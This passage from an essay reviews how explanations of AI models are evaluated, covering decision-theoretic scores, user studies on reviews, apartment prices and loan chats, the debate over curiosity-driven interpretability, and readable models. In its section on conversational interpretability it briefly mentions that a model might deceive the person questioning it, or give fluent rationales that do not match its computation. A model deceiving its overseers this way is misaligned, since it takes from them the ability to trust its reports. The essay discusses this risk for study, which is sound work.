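However, the formula can give a low value even when an explanation would help, because a person may have the information but use it badly. A doctor who reads the risk scale backwards, for example, would biopsy every low-risk patient and wait on every high-risk one, scoring 0.22. An ideal reasoner who saw her decisions could reverse them and score 0.62, so the human-complementary value is zero. But an explanation that made her notice the mistake could raise her score by 0.40. A low value is a reason to doubt that people lack information, but their actual scores also matter in judging whether they need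 help.

The *behavioral value* is the difference in people's average score with and without the explanation, ideally measured in an experiment that randomly assigns who sees it. Suppose that, with the explanation, the original doctor biopsies five sixths of the high-risk patients and one fourteenth of the low-risk ones. Her score rises from 0.54 to 0.58, half of the possible gain. The value can also be negative. If the explanation made her so nervous that she biopsied all the high-risk patients but also three sevenths of the low-risk ones, her score would fall to 0.50, although she would miss fewer cases of the disease.

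A related paper by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), uses this approach to design explanations as well as judge them. Its new method, ILIV-SHAP, accounts for what the information reveals about the outcome that the user's score depends on, as well as about the model's prediction. In an experiment, people performed better with ILIV-SHAP than with an existing explanation strategy.

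### The same information for another user

All these numbers depend on the score for waiting. Another doctor might treat frail patients, for whom a biopsy is so dangerous that waiting scores 0.95. She would wait even when a patient's risk is 0.9. Her baseline and benchmark are both 0.95, so no explanation of the model's prediction can improve this decision for her, even though the model and the patients' risks are the same.

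| Score for waiting | Best single choice for everyone | Baseline | Benchmark | Theoretic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Biopsy | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.20 | Biopsy | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 0.34 | Either | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | Wait | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | Wait | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | Wait | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The information is worth most to a user who would otherwise find the choice a toss-up.

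Which of two explanations is better can also depend on the user. Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do with the explanation alone, R(Z). They call R(Z) − R(∅) the explanation's independent value and R(X) − R(Z) its contextual value, which is what the user can still gain from the inputs. Suppose one explanation highlights a suspicious shadow in two thirds of the high-risk patients and in nobody else, while another highlights a harmless pattern in half of the low-risk patients and in nobody else. For a user who scores 0.5 by waiting, the first explanation has an independent value of 0.08 and the second has none, because patients without the pattern still have a risk just under 0.5. For a user who scores 0.2 by waiting, the first has no independent value and the second has a value of 0.035.

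This is a problem when researchers don't know the user's scores. Doctors may worry more about missing a disease in a younger patient than in an older one, but few could put the difference into numbers. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value over a class of scores and reporting the worst case. They also show how to check whether one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision. Researchers only need to compare the two signals for users who switch from one action to the other at each possible probability of disease. By this test, neither the shadow nor the harmless pattern is at least as good as the other for every decision.

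The worst case is only informative if the class is fairly narrow. Over all possible scores, the information in the biopsy example is worth zero in the worst case, because some users would never order a biopsy and others always would, regardless of the information. If the score for waiting is between 0.4 and 0.6, the information is worth at least 0.09. So researchers need to know something about the user's preferences, but not exactly what they are.

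Hullman warns in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that participants need to know the scores too. Many studies leave people to guess what counts as doing well, or analyse the results by a different rule from the one they gave. If participants in a biopsy study privately think that missing the disease would be terrible and that waiting deserves only 0.05, they will biopsy everybody. If the researchers then count waiting as 0.5, the participants will average 0.34, worse than ignoring the patients altogether, even though they made the best possible choices by their own scores.

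### Estimating the ceiling from real data

In the invented example, everyone knows that there are two risk groups. Real scans or texts are all different, so the benchmark's ideal reasoner could memorise the right answer for each one and get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases. They use one part of the data to estimate how often each state occurs in each group, test the resulting decisions on the rest, and discard any grouping that does noticeably better on the first part than on the rest.

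They tried this on hospital records with chest X-rays, using blood tests to identify heart dysfunction. Waiting scored 0.5, and the theoretic value again happened to be about 0.12, roughly a quarter of that baseline. They then calculated the independent values of four kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP, the most similar case with the same prediction, and the most similar case with a different one. The similar cases were worth more than LIME or SHAP, but all four were worth far less than the inputs, so even with the best of them, a doctor would have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray and the records.

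Grouping throws away details that a person might use, so someone who sees the original scan could beat a benchmark set by an ideal reasoner who had only the grouped version. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the grouped version too. Few doctors seem likely to agree to that, and people in the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed had read the full texts. For tasks like these, the benchmark is better treated as an estimate of what is possible than as a strict upper limit.

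### Hotel reviews, sentiment and a toxic model

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two published experiments and one simulation. In all three, a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so a gain of 0.10 means 10 more correct decisions in every 100.

| Task | What people saw without an explanation | Who made the decisions | Gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | The review and the model's label | 80 crowd workers per condition | 0.07 to 0.10 |
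| Judge whether a review is positive | The review, the model's label and its confidence | About 100 crowd workers per condition | About 0 |
| Spot a model trained on toxic comments | A prompt and the model's continuation | A language model | 0.00 to 0.04 |

The hotel data come from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Participants each judged 20 reviews, a mix of genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fakes written by other crowd workers. Without help, they were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance, while the model was right 87% of the time. Seeing the model's label raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Accuracy rose to 69.7% when the label came with two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, and to 72.5% when it came with a heatmap of the ten words with the most weight in the model.

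These are substantial gains. If the 1,600 judgments in each condition were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.05 to 0.11 for the similar reviews and 0.07 to 0.14 for the heatmap. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because each person made 20 of the judgments.

But random heatmaps, which highlighted words without regard to their weight, also produced a gain in the range that Guo and colleagues report. The comparison group saw the model's label but didn't know how accurate the model was, and many ignored the label, which probably explains the gain. When Lai and Tan told another group that the model was about 87% accurate and gave them no explanation, that group's accuracy was 74.6%, higher than with the heatmap. Even people who were told, falsely, that the model was only 50% accurate did better than people who were told nothing about its accuracy.

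A rough calculation suggests that people who saw the heatmap owed nearly all of their accuracy to following a good model more often, and very little to noticing when it was wrong. They followed the model's label, which was right 87% of the time, in 78.7% of cases. If they had followed it equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, they would have been correct in 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2% of cases. They were actually correct in 72.5%. With a bad model, the same heatmap might have made their decisions worse.

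A positive behavioral value shows that people decided better when they had the explanation, but not that they learned anything from its content. To test that, researchers need to compare the explanation with something like a random heatmap or a sentence stating the model's accuracy.

The sentiment experiment used a much tougher comparison. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier studies mostly found benefits from explanations when the model was far better than the people and would have done even better alone. So they chose examples on which the model and people were about equally accurate. For beer and book reviews, the model was right 84% of the time. Everyone who got help saw the model's label and its confidence, and there was a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which people wouldn't earn by blindly copying the model.

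People who saw the model's label and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, better than the model alone and people without help (82%). People who also saw LIME highlights for the model's answer scored 88%. The difference is about −1 percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 1, judging from the published averages and spreads. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers, highlighting both only when the model was unsure, and having a person choose the highlights. None of these significantly improved accuracy over showing the label and confidence alone, and neither did written explanations for a set of law school admission questions.

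Explaining the model's answer generally made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. On the book reviews, however, people did 5% better when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to be careful.

The two experiments differ in what the comparison group knew about the model's reliability and in how much people could gain, so they don't show that explanations help people detect fake reviews but not judge sentiment. In the hotel study, people could have raised their accuracy from 61.9% to 87% by copying the model. In the beer study, they were already 89% accurate, so even a perfect explanation could have added no more than 11 percentage points. Both experiments used crowd workers on tasks that need little training, and Bansal and colleagues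 caution that their result may not carry over to experts such as doctors. A meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite found no significant benefit from explanations across many studies of people making decisions with AI.

The toxic-model task is an attempt to do the same for mechanistic interpretability. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on comments that weren't toxic. For each test case, they picked one of the two at random and had it continue a piece of text. The auditor had to decide whether this model was the toxic one. Some auditors also got descriptions of one to five of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). These descriptions raised accuracy by 0.00 to 0.04, depending on how many the auditor saw.

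The language model Qwen3-14B wrote the feature descriptions and also played the auditor, so no human took part. Its two prompts differed in more than the features, because only the one with SAE descriptions began by telling it that it was a security analyst. Neither prompt gave the share of toxic models, although Hullman lists this prior among the things participants need to know. The simulation shows how to turn an audit into a decision problem, but its gain of 0.04 or less is weak evidence about what SAEs can do for a human auditor.

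The ceiling may be too low for the auditor. Hullman writes that no explanation can exceed it, because an explanation only extracts what is already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. This works for the biopsy, where the doctor wants to know about the patient. But the auditor wants to know about the model, and two models can produce the same text for different internal reasons. If the SAE features come from inside the audited model, they may contain information that the prompt and text do not. Even an ideal auditor could then gain from them, so the benchmark would have to include the model's internal activity as an input.

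### What the score leaves out

Hullman admits that choosing a decision problem is still a matter of judgment. But she thinks defining the problem precisely helps, because when two studies disagree, researchers can trace the disagreement to a particular part of the problem, such as the prior or the scoring rule.

A more serious worry is that the score or the data may be wrong for the decision. Guo and colleagues give the example of an investor choosing among start-ups that hope to disrupt a market. Data on past companies may be a poor guide to which will succeed, so there is no reliable way to estimate how likely each outcome is given what the investor can see. The researchers accept that decision theory is poorly suited to some cases like this. Considering a range of scores helps when the investor's preferences are unclear, but it doesn't make up for unrepresentative data.

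One reader of Hullman's blog post on the paper, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, pointed out that a radiologist is responsible for her decisions and may be unwilling to defend "the machine said yes" after something goes wrong. She might refuse to use an accurate black box but accept a less accurate tool that provides explanations. The framework can account for part of this. If the biopsy doctor scores 0.54 alone, would score 0.60 with a black box that she won't use, and scores 0.58 with the explainable tool, the tool has improved her decisions by 0.04. Her wish to be able to answer for a decision is harder to express as a score, and it may matter to her even when the explanation doesn't change what she does.

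Another reader argued that using a black box to make decisions about people fails to respect them, and that an explanation might partly make up for this whether or not it improves the decision. The reader also imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. The prediction is accurate, and the explanation is that the department mistreats women. Some students who learned this might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would have made their decisions worse as measured by later regret, but they would say they now care about something other than avoiding regret.

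Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover explanations that are useful because they show that the decision problem was the wrong one. But she doubted that this excuses much existing research. As far as she can tell, researchers who are vague about their goals usually aren't exploring such cases, and struggle to state a goal even where a simple score would do. That seems a fair criticism of the field, but it doesn't help anyone evaluate the counsellor's explanation. The explanation looks harmful if we score the student by what she wanted before she read it, but may look helpful if we score her by what she wanted afterwards, and decision theory doesn't determine which to use.

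## The view that understanding models needs no named user

Some interpretability researchers want to know how neural networks work, much as astronomers want to know how galaxies form. They aren't trying to inform any decision, and they don't think anyone should have to name a user before doing this research.

### Galileo's telescope

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, defends this attitude in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about Venetian glass. He first told it at a workshop whose organisers had asked for his opinion of Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In that post, Neel Nanda's team announced that it had shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on problems with a measurable benefit for AI safety.

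One argument for studying models without a named user is an analogy with the telescope. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano ground lenses for spectacles, which had a clear use and clear users. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. The next year, Galileo built his own, improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold, and showed ships fifty miles away to the Venetian senators, who doubled his salary. He then found the moons of Jupiter by pointing it at the sky, though no user needed those observations.

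Bau thinks AI has brought a similar moment. Until now, humans were the only clear example of rational thought. Researchers now have another, which they can take apart neuron by neuron, so old questions about thinking, belief and meaning may become scientific ones. He would pursue them "even if there is no practical reason" to. When a reader objected that Galileo was not looking at the stars idly, Bau agreed, and added to the post that Galileo had been following the dispute over whether the Earth moves. Bau is therefore defending curiosity about a particular question, even if the answer has no intended user.

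The story supports the claim that understanding is worth having for its own sake. It gives weaker support to the claim that curiosity leads to practical benefits, because here a practical product made the discovery possible. Orgad and colleagues nevertheless interpret Bau as arguing that we don't yet know which techniques will lead to useful insights. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes that argument more directly, saying that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and certainly not before they had the theories. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) adds that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and that AI researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end.

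These lists include only successes, so to know whether undirected research is a good bet, we would also need to count the obscure fields that stayed obscure.

Even if nobody can predict which findings will be useful, it also doesn't follow that asking for a use selects the wrong work. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 10 will eventually matter a great deal, and can afford to fund 50. Exactly 50 of them name a use. If proposals that name a use are just as likely to be important as those that don't, the funder will get about 5 of the important ones by choosing those 50, the same as by choosing at random. The requirement does harm only if important work is rarer among proposals that name a use, for example if only 2 of those 50 are important.

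The commenter's view is roughly that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, but expects too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. Both are plausible guesses about what researchers are like, but neither side offers measurements.

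### Explanations inside the network

A more philosophical defence starts from the "Explanatory View Hypothesis", which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose this hypothesis in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the regularities in the world, such as the equation that, given a starting point, reproduces all of a pendulum's positions over an hour. Training data contain regularities because they come from that world. A network that does well on cases it has never seen must have captured some of them, and its internal computations are the reason it gives the answers it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of those computations the "ur-explanation". This account won't always be interesting, since a network may have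 memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. Suppose two lenders use the same loan formula. One lender's program adds the points for income and address, then subtracts the penalty for late payments. For the refused applicant, it calculates 16 + 6 = 22, then 22 − 5 = 17. The other program subtracts the penalty before adding the points for address, so it calculates 16 − 5 = 11, then 11 + 6 = 17. Both programs give every applicant the same score, so a description of the second would correctly predict the first's outputs. But it would be wrong about how the first program reaches them, because it would give the intermediate result as 11 instead of 22.

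The applicant has no reason to care about this difference, since the same changes would get her the loan from either lender. A programmer who wanted to alter one of the steps would care. But the description is wrong about the first program whether or not such a programmer exists.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use four criteria to define a mechanistic explanation.

| Criterion | What the explanation must do | What this excludes |
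|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Explain the network itself | Accounts of the larger system, such as the reasoning a chatbot writes out before it answers |
| Ontic | Refer to things that really exist in the network | Convenient idealisations, even ones that predict well |
| Causal-mechanistic | Trace the steps from input to output without gaps | Correlations, general laws, and statements of what a part is for |
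| Falsifiable | Risk being shown wrong | Accounts that fit any result |

A SHAP list fails the causal-mechanistic test because it gives each input's contribution but not the steps between input and output. The experiment that swapped a "Texas" feature for a "California" one does much better, though a strict reader could ask whether features taken from an imitation of the network are ontic, meaning real parts of the network itself.

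None of the criteria mentions a reader, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do consider readers when they discuss the limits of their view. On how closely the steps must match, they endorse a maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and say that the right scale depends on the interpreter's goals. Somebody who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more detail than somebody who wants to steer it roughly. The best explanation also depends on which concepts the interpreter already has. Their view is therefore limited to the claim that the fit between account and network is a matter of fact once someone has fixed the inputs, the precision and the measure, which people with different purposes will fix differently.

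Understanding also requires someone able to understand. A network might rely on "alien concepts" that no human could grasp even with help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand at least most of what matters in a network's behaviour, and they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed otherwise. They leave arguing for the conjecture to future work.

### Induction heads and later architectures

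Induction heads may be an example from interpretability of a discovery with an unforeseen use. An induction head is a component that continues repeated patterns in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor". Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in 2021 and argued a year later that the heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training.

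Transformers look back over the whole text, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. State-space models need less because they carry forward a summary of fixed size. Early versions updated the summary by the same rule for every word, so they were bad at keeping "Okafor" and discarding words that wouldn't matter. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, lets each word affect how the summary changes. According to Orgad and colleagues, induction heads directly influenced Mamba's design. Potts instead says induction heads led to two other architectures, H3 and BASED.

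Both accounts give the link a single sentence in a list of successes, and it looks weaker in the architecture papers. H3's designers tested existing state-space models on small artificial tasks, one of which required a model to do what an induction head does. The models did badly, so the designers built a new layer to do better. Gu and Dao used a similar task to motivate Mamba, but they also used a copying task that was not based on induction heads, and they related their solution to the gates that recurrent networks had used since the 1990s. The discovery of induction heads therefore gave designers a good test but contributed much less to the design. They might well have managed without the discovery, because older tasks also tested whether a model could recall something from earlier in a text.

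The Anthropic researchers made the discovery in the hope that understanding models would help make them safe, not out of pure curiosity. The people who used the result wanted efficient language models. That fits the claim that uses are hard to predict, but some safety researchers would not welcome this use. Orgad and colleagues note that some of them treat performance gains from interpretability as a "dual use" problem. Another commenter on the *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* post argues that curiosity about intelligence was the main driver of AI progress for decades, and so helped to create the dangers that safety researchers now worry about. The claim that uses are hard to predict therefore applies to harmful uses as well as beneficial ones.

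One partial success can't show how often this happens. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that in most citations of interpretability papers, the citing researchers don't credit the work with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. That is discouraging, but we would also expect it if a few findings mattered enormously and the rest hardly at all.

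### What the critics would still require

Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work "imperative", but they also want usefulness to become a common criterion for judging research, which is harder to reconcile with Bau's view. The original account of induction heads did not propose a new architecture. A reviewer who scored it for concrete, tested actions would have marked it down, even if that reviewer valued exploration in general. Conferences and labs have limited places, so even an optional criterion can determine who gets them.

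Moshkovitz and colleagues base their requirements on what a paper claims, so they exempt work aimed at scientific understanding. Researchers who report a mechanism have to show that the network works that way. If they add that the mechanism will help doctors, they need evidence about doctors. This division seems right. It leaves Bau free to study what he likes, but it does not let researchers defend a claim about doctors by saying that their work was only basic science.

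Interpretability research without a named user still needs tests that could show it is wrong. The Google DeepMind team says that researchers seeking scientific understanding can worry less about how their work will change the world, but should still check their insights against objective tasks. For example, they could use their account of a model to predict which small change to a prompt will stop the model from behaving deceptively. The team says researchers can explore first and choose the task afterwards, but suggests reviewing progress after about two weeks.

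*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes two tests, neither involving a user, for people who want to understand networks completely. One replaces a feature's real activity with the activity that its written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. The other disables everything outside a proposed circuit, a small set of components thought to produce some behaviour, and checks whether the behaviour remains.

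By such measures, there has been some progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Leo Gao's group at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is not like for like, because the group trained new models to be simple inside, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. On the strictest tests Gao can think of, every current technique scores zero, but having such tests is still better than having none. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that explainability has no clear signal of progress, and Gao's measures are a reasonable answer for this kind of research.

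### Whether the researcher is the user

Treating the researcher as the user of basic science is one way to settle the dispute, but it gives the researcher no guidance that an ordinary scientific test wouldn't give. Decision theory can accommodate such a user. For example, the possible states are that induction heads produce most in-context learning or that they don't, the actions are to accept or reject the hypothesis that they do, and a correct verdict scores 1. That score reflects only the researcher's aim of being right.

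It also uses the word "user" more broadly than the critics do. Orgad and colleagues' table of audiences includes researchers, and Gu and Dao would qualify because they were building a better language model. Someone who uses one circuit to understand another would not, because the critics require an action to serve a goal outside interpretability. Without that restriction, every paper would have at least one user, its author, so asking researchers to name a user would not rule out any paper.

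Naming the researcher as the audience usefully limits what the work can claim. An account written in terms of attention heads may give another specialist what they need to check it, yet mean nothing to a radiologist. Bau would probably not object to this limit. He divides his lab's research goals into detecting deception, expanding human insight and answering scientific questions, and although his talk defends the science, he ranks human insight as the most important. He cites work by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The researchers could study AlphaZero's internals without grandmasters, but needed them to find out whether the concepts could be taught.

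## Explanations meant to serve several audiences at once

A lender's developers, its regulator and the applicants it rejects all have questions about the same model. If the lender writes a separate explanation for each group, it has to keep them all accurate, and critics may wonder why they differ. To avoid designing for one reader at a time, some researchers propose models that everyone can read, records that answer different people's questions side by side, and conversations in which readers ask for what they need.

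### One model for everyone to read

Rudin argues that readable models "provide their own explanations", so nobody has to decide which simplified account each audience should get. One example is her set of three rules for predicting re-arrest within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

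Suppose a court applies the rules to a 19-year-old man with no record. His lawyer can see that the prediction of arrest depends only on his age and sex, and that it would change on his 21st birthday. An auditor looking for sex discrimination will find that the first rule applies only to men. The judge can see that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that herself. According to Rudin, the proprietary tool COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the charge, but many judges may not know this. All three get what they need from the same few lines, although nobody designed those lines for any one of them.

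A model with few inputs also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff got each of COMPAS's 130 or so inputs wrong 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error. With the three inputs in Rudin's rules, about 3% would.

Rudin denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. She suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

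But Rudin's own definition brings the reader back in. She says there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability, and that developers usually constrain a readable model's form so that it is "useful to someone" or respects what experts know about the domain. Her method for finding short lists of rules minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. The right choice of λ depends partly on who will read the result. A statistician with a free afternoon could work through twenty rules, but a judge with five minutes per case probably could not.

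Somebody also has to choose the model's form. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that user studies conflict over whether rules or weighted sums, such as the loan score, help people more. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) suggests personalising the choice of model to individual users when several readable models predict equally well. That might help each user, but they would no longer all be inspecting the same model.

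### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Rudin's argument shows that people *can* find a readable model's flaws. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether they do. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some of them saw its formula:

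price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw only the model's predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and chose apartments for which both versions gave almost the same predictions. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had about 250 people in each of five groups, one of which had no model. People in the other groups guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box. Following them more closely would have improved their estimates,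 because the model was more accurate than the people in every group.

The researchers also included apartments for which the model was badly wrong. One, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-input formula predicted $1,190,000. People who had a model estimated this apartment's price less accurately than people who had none. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula gave $1,516,000, because it adds as much for a third bathroom as for the first. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated figure than people who couldn't.

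| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of a visible formula on correcting the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Cut prices to a tenth, closer to the rest of the country | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing them the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Warned half of the people about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

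Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. The last two experiments fit this explanation, since people did better when they looked at each apartment themselves first or were warned that an apartment was unusual. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices, though this finding comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

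The researchers easily spotted the flaw in the formula. They saw that it added $350,000 per bathroom, realised that it would overprice a small apartment with many bathrooms, and invented one to exploit this. Seeing the same formula made participants more likely to miss the mistake. The researchers were looking for cases that would break the model, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. If everyone can inspect the model itself, nobody has to wonder whether an explanation matches it, but whether seeing the formula helps still depends on the reader and the task.

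These experiments used one simple model and laypeople, and the researchers caution that professionals might behave differently. Wortman Vaughan's *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a later study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) that tested data scientists. It compared SHAP with a generalized additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. In a survey of 197 data scientists, those with the readable model answered more questions about the plots correctly and felt more confident. When the researchers tampered with the plots, people found the explanations less reasonable but did not become more suspicious of the model or the tool. In an earlier round of 11 interviews, one data scientist using the readable model noticed that being 38 seemed to raise people's income more than any other age. The pattern was an artefact of missing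 values, but the data scientist decided that it "makes sense".

### One record, several marked answers

*Explanation for Whom?*, from the 2026 ICML conference, starts from a developer and a regulator who read the same attribution plot carefully and disagree about whether it explains anything. The refused loan applicant's case shows how this could happen. Her plot assigns −2 to income, −9 to years at her address and −5 to late payments. Suppose half of the lender's applicants are renters, who average 2 years at their address, and half are homeowners, who average 8. The plot satisfies the developer, who wanted to know why she scored below the average applicant. It doesn't show what the regulator wanted to know, which is whether the lender would have refused a typical homeowner with the same income and payment record.

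A more faithful plot wouldn't settle the disagreement, because this one already describes the formula exactly. Faithfulness, sparsity and stability all concern how an explanation relates to the model. According to the paper, they reveal little about how it relates to somebody's question. The paper compares this with a problem in Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, in which we explain a fact by deducing it from laws and circumstances. Anyone with the formula can deduce that the applicant scores 17, that 17 is below 20, and that the lender will therefore refuse her. This deduction is correct, but it doesn't answer the developer's why-question or the regulator's.

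The proposed remedy is "hospitality", a property of the record of a decision. In a hospitable record, several legitimate questions about a case each get a marked answer drawn from the same decision, and the places where the answers diverge stay visible. For the applicant, it might contain these entries:

| Question | Point of comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did she score below average? | The average applicant, who scores 33 | Mostly her short time at the address (−9) |
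| Would the lender have refused a typical homeowner with her income and payment record? | The same applicant with 8 years at the address | No, the score would have been 35 |
| What could she change now? | The cutoff of 20 | Her income, from 40 to 47.5 thousand |

The first and last answers seem to disagree about how much income matters. A record for several audiences would include both, with a note that they use different comparisons. If the lender reduced the record to a single verdict, such as "refused mainly for short residence", the applicant would lose the advice about income and the regulator would lose the comparison with homeowners.

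The usual alternative is to tailor explanations, as in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, where designers start by asking who will receive the explanation. The lender would give its developers the plot, the regulator a compliance report and the applicant a letter about income. All three could be accurate, but the applicant would never learn that a typical homeowner with her income and payment record would have got the loan. A shared record would let her see this and use it in a complaint. This seems to be hospitality's main advantage over tailoring, and it matters most when the readers' interests conflict.

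A hospitable record still requires thought about audiences, because somebody has to decide which questions are legitimate. The lender has an obvious reason to leave out the comparison with homeowners. Still, outsiders can argue about a list of questions more easily than about a baseline hidden in SHAP's settings, and a regulator could require particular entries. A bigger practical worry is that the record gives every reader more to take in. In the apartment experiments, extra information about the model made people overlook a third bathroom, so a hospitable record would need testing with people who have a decision to make.

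### Letting the reader ask

An explanation given through conversation can leave out what a particular reader doesn't need. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help people understand it through a multi-turn conversation. The model would keep track of what a person understands and where they are confused, and would offer clarifications unprompted, as a good teacher does. For example, it could infer that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. Designers wouldn't need to know in advance who the reader is, because the model would infer this from the reader's questions and mistakes.

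Kim and colleagues value this understanding for its own sake and for any task it helps with. They accept that conversation is a poor way to get a complete account of a model, and they recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work, where a model might deceive the person questioning it.

A cooperative model's account of itself can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but struggle to state the rules of their grammar. For example, a model may handle long documents badly but be unable to report it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly warns that a fluent rationale need not reflect the computation that produced the output. The danger may be greater in a conversation, because a model can make a mistaken account more persuasive by tailoring it to what the reader finds convincing.

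Kim and colleagues suggest having the person predict, after the conversation, what the model will do in new cases. This should catch many such mistakes. For example, if the model's explanation is that it rates flowery answers highly, a developer should be able to predict which new answers will get high ratings. If the model actually rates long answers highly, many of these predictions will be wrong, however clear the conversation was.

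Another precaution is to have separate software compute the explanation and let the language model only pass it on. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tried this with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. For each application, people first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision. One group saw only the recommendation. The other groups could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals, through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats, or a chat with the language model GPT-4.

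| | Recommendation only | Dashboard | Basic scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |

The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. But people with any of the explanations were much more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and significantly more so with GPT-4 than with the dashboard. He and colleagues suspect the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. They write in their abstract that chat improved understanding, but they found no significant difference when they tested the scripted chats against the dashboard. On a rough objective measure, which compared the three inputs people considered most important with SHAP's ranking, the GPT-4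 group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so its results are more tentative.

### Planning an afternoon

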